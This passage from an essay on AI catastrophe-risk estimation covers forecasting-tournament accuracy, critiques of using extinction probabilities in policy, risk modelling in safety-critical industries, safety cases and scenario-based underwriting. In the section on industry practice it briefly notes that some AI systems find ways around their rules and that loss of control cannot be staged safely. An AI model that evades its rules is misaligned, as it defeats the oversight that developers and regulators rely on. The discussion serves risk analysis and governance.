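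Neither group is a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates can also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute staff member thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who are more used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

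By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
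| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four tests were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four measure how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one test counted four times, and a single row favours the experts by only two to four to one. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the results are not a basis for choosing whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

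They weaken one argument for the lower estimates, that AI would advance slowly, but provide little evidence about what very capable AI would do. The forecasts also predate the release of ChatGPT, so a regulator who quotes them today is quoting opinions from October 2022.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters did better at this only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and talk to each other a lot. This skill may have little to do with judging the future.

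### Whether such probabilities should inform policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use these numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail here:

- **Past cases:** insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from similar drivers, but extinction through AI resembles nothing in the record.
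- **Theory:** astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because physics connects them to the many small ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress or loss of control.
- **Personal judgement:** the upper quartile of the tournament's AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12%, at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters.

A good track record can't validate the third method, because overestimating the probability of rare events barely changes a forecaster's score. One hypothetical comparison is between a forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, each needs to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the first has a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. Giving them the same events would cut this to roughly 100,000,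 because most of the luck would then affect both scores equally. That is still far more forecasts than anyone could collect for catastrophes, which is consistent with the earlier result that a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost perfectly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. These are good reasons for caution about any survey. Their argument about incentives is weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so they conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of the range. But the best report under this score is the average of the possible probabilities. For someone who considers 1% and 0.01%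 equally plausible, the average is about 0.5%. This looks high because the range is so wide, but it is also the correct probability to use when calculating an expected loss.

Their point about legitimacy is harder to answer. A government that restricts the release of AI models burdens particular people and owes them a reason, and "the median forecaster said 3%" is a weak one. But a government that leaves the probability out and does nothing is still acting as if the risk were too small to justify restrictions, and the lack of a reference class is no better a reason for believing that. Their argument does support publishing the reasoning along with the number, so that people can dispute a particular step.

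People who disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe can still agree on what to do. When the tournament's participants had to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### What safety-critical industries do

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared five industries. All of them combine probabilities with tests that largely ignore probability:

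| Industry | Tests that set probability aside | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand a fixed list of accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe | Estimated frequencies for thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Ratings of how likely and how severe each hazard is |
| Finance | Banks must survive a severe imaginary recession | Limits on losses at a chosen level of confidence |
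| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws | Simulated yearly losses in money |
| US Navy submarines | Builders must supply verified evidence that the hull stays watertight | Only for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

The fixed tests cover a set of scenarios without weighting them, much as a worst-case rule does. Everyone can see which scenarios are on the list, but an accident missing from it goes untested. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant involved a series of equipment failures and human errors that was hard to anticipate with the traditional tests. The probabilistic method covers far more sequences and combines them into a risk profile. The submarine programme refuses to certify anything on that basis because nobody can verify the probabilities.

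AI developers cannot yet copy the fixed tests. Nobody can write a complete list of accidents for a system with so many uses, some systems find ways around their rules, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI that engineers can prove is safe. Meanwhile, they outline a system in which developers estimate the probability and size of harm, independent experts audit the estimates, and a regulator compares them with a limit set in advance. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks.

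Most published assessments measure only what an AI model can do. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is just an input to a risk estimate, because it omits who would misuse the ability, how, and with what result. A developer who sets a safety threshold on such a score has in effect chosen one model of the danger, in which the score is a proxy for harm, and usually gives no probability of harm under any other model.

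Many developers and researchers prefer a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. If safety depends on ten independent claims that are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 90%. Doubting a claim in a safety case makes the system look less safe, whereas doubting a step in Carlsmith's chain makes catastrophe look less likely, so two careful analysts with the same doubts can reach opposite conclusions. Touzet and colleagues warn that a persuasive safety case can also draw attention away from failures its writers never considered, and they recommend building it on a separate model of what could go wrong.

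Thresholds based on the pace of AI progress also depend on the choice of model. METR's estimates of the recent speed-up at Anthropic fell on both sides of a doubling, depending on the method. A promise to add safeguards once the pace of progress had doubled would therefore take effect under only some of those methods. If the promise also counted expected progress, it could take effect sooner, and the timing would depend partly on which curve the developer chose.

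### Writing the scenarios first

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from the problem of catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Their model is an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. It gives insurers a detailed story, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta from a named street corner, and asks what they would have to pay. For AI, the procedure would be:

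1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the points at which someone could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and the losses.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates when real incidents occur.
4. The agency combines the results into an estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the parts of the estimate.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

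The combined estimate is the sum of the expected yearly losses from all the scenarios. A scenario with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss adds $100 million a year, whereas an analyst who relies only on the historical record adds nothing for events that have not happened. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to be independent. They expect the process to restrain alarm as well as complacency, because a story that sounds frightening in outline may look implausible once someone fills in the details.

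Adding up such detailed scenarios also causes problems. The chance of that exact bomb on that exact corner is minute, and the sum of a few hundred such scenarios would miss nearly all the variations on them. If the underwriters instead price the general type of event, the scenarios overlap and the sum counts some losses twice. The proposal is also untested for AI, but it discloses more than most current practice because readers would see each scenario with its estimate and could notice what was missing.

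### One number or a range

The main argument for a single probability is that decision-makers need one. A ministry dividing a budget between pandemics, nuclear war and AI cannot compare three wide ranges, and an expected loss depends only on the pooled probability. Ranges are also easy to abuse, because anyone can widen one by adding an eccentric model, and each side can then quote the end it likes.

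A pooled estimate hides how much the models disagree, and therefore whether it would be worth finding out which one is right. Published estimates also cover different outcomes. Hadshar lists figures for AI that range from 0.0005% to 10%, a factor of 20,000, but the lowest is for extinction and the highest is for any permanent loss of humanity's potential. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about AI and some from the difference in definition, and readers can't separate the two from the numbers alone.

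The better practice is to publish each model's estimate, the weights and the pooled result, and then to state where the decision would change. For example, a precaution that removes 1% of the risk of a catastrophe valued at $100 trillion is worth buying for $10 billion if the catastrophe's probability is above 1%. The tournament's median estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts, so a regulator could go ahead without deciding which group to believe. If the precaution costs $50 billion, the probability has to be above 5%, and only the experts' median justifies it. A linear pool of the two medians favours the precaution if the experts get more than about 29% of the weight. If the regulator publishes that threshold, people who trust the superforecasters more can see exactly where they disagree with the decision.
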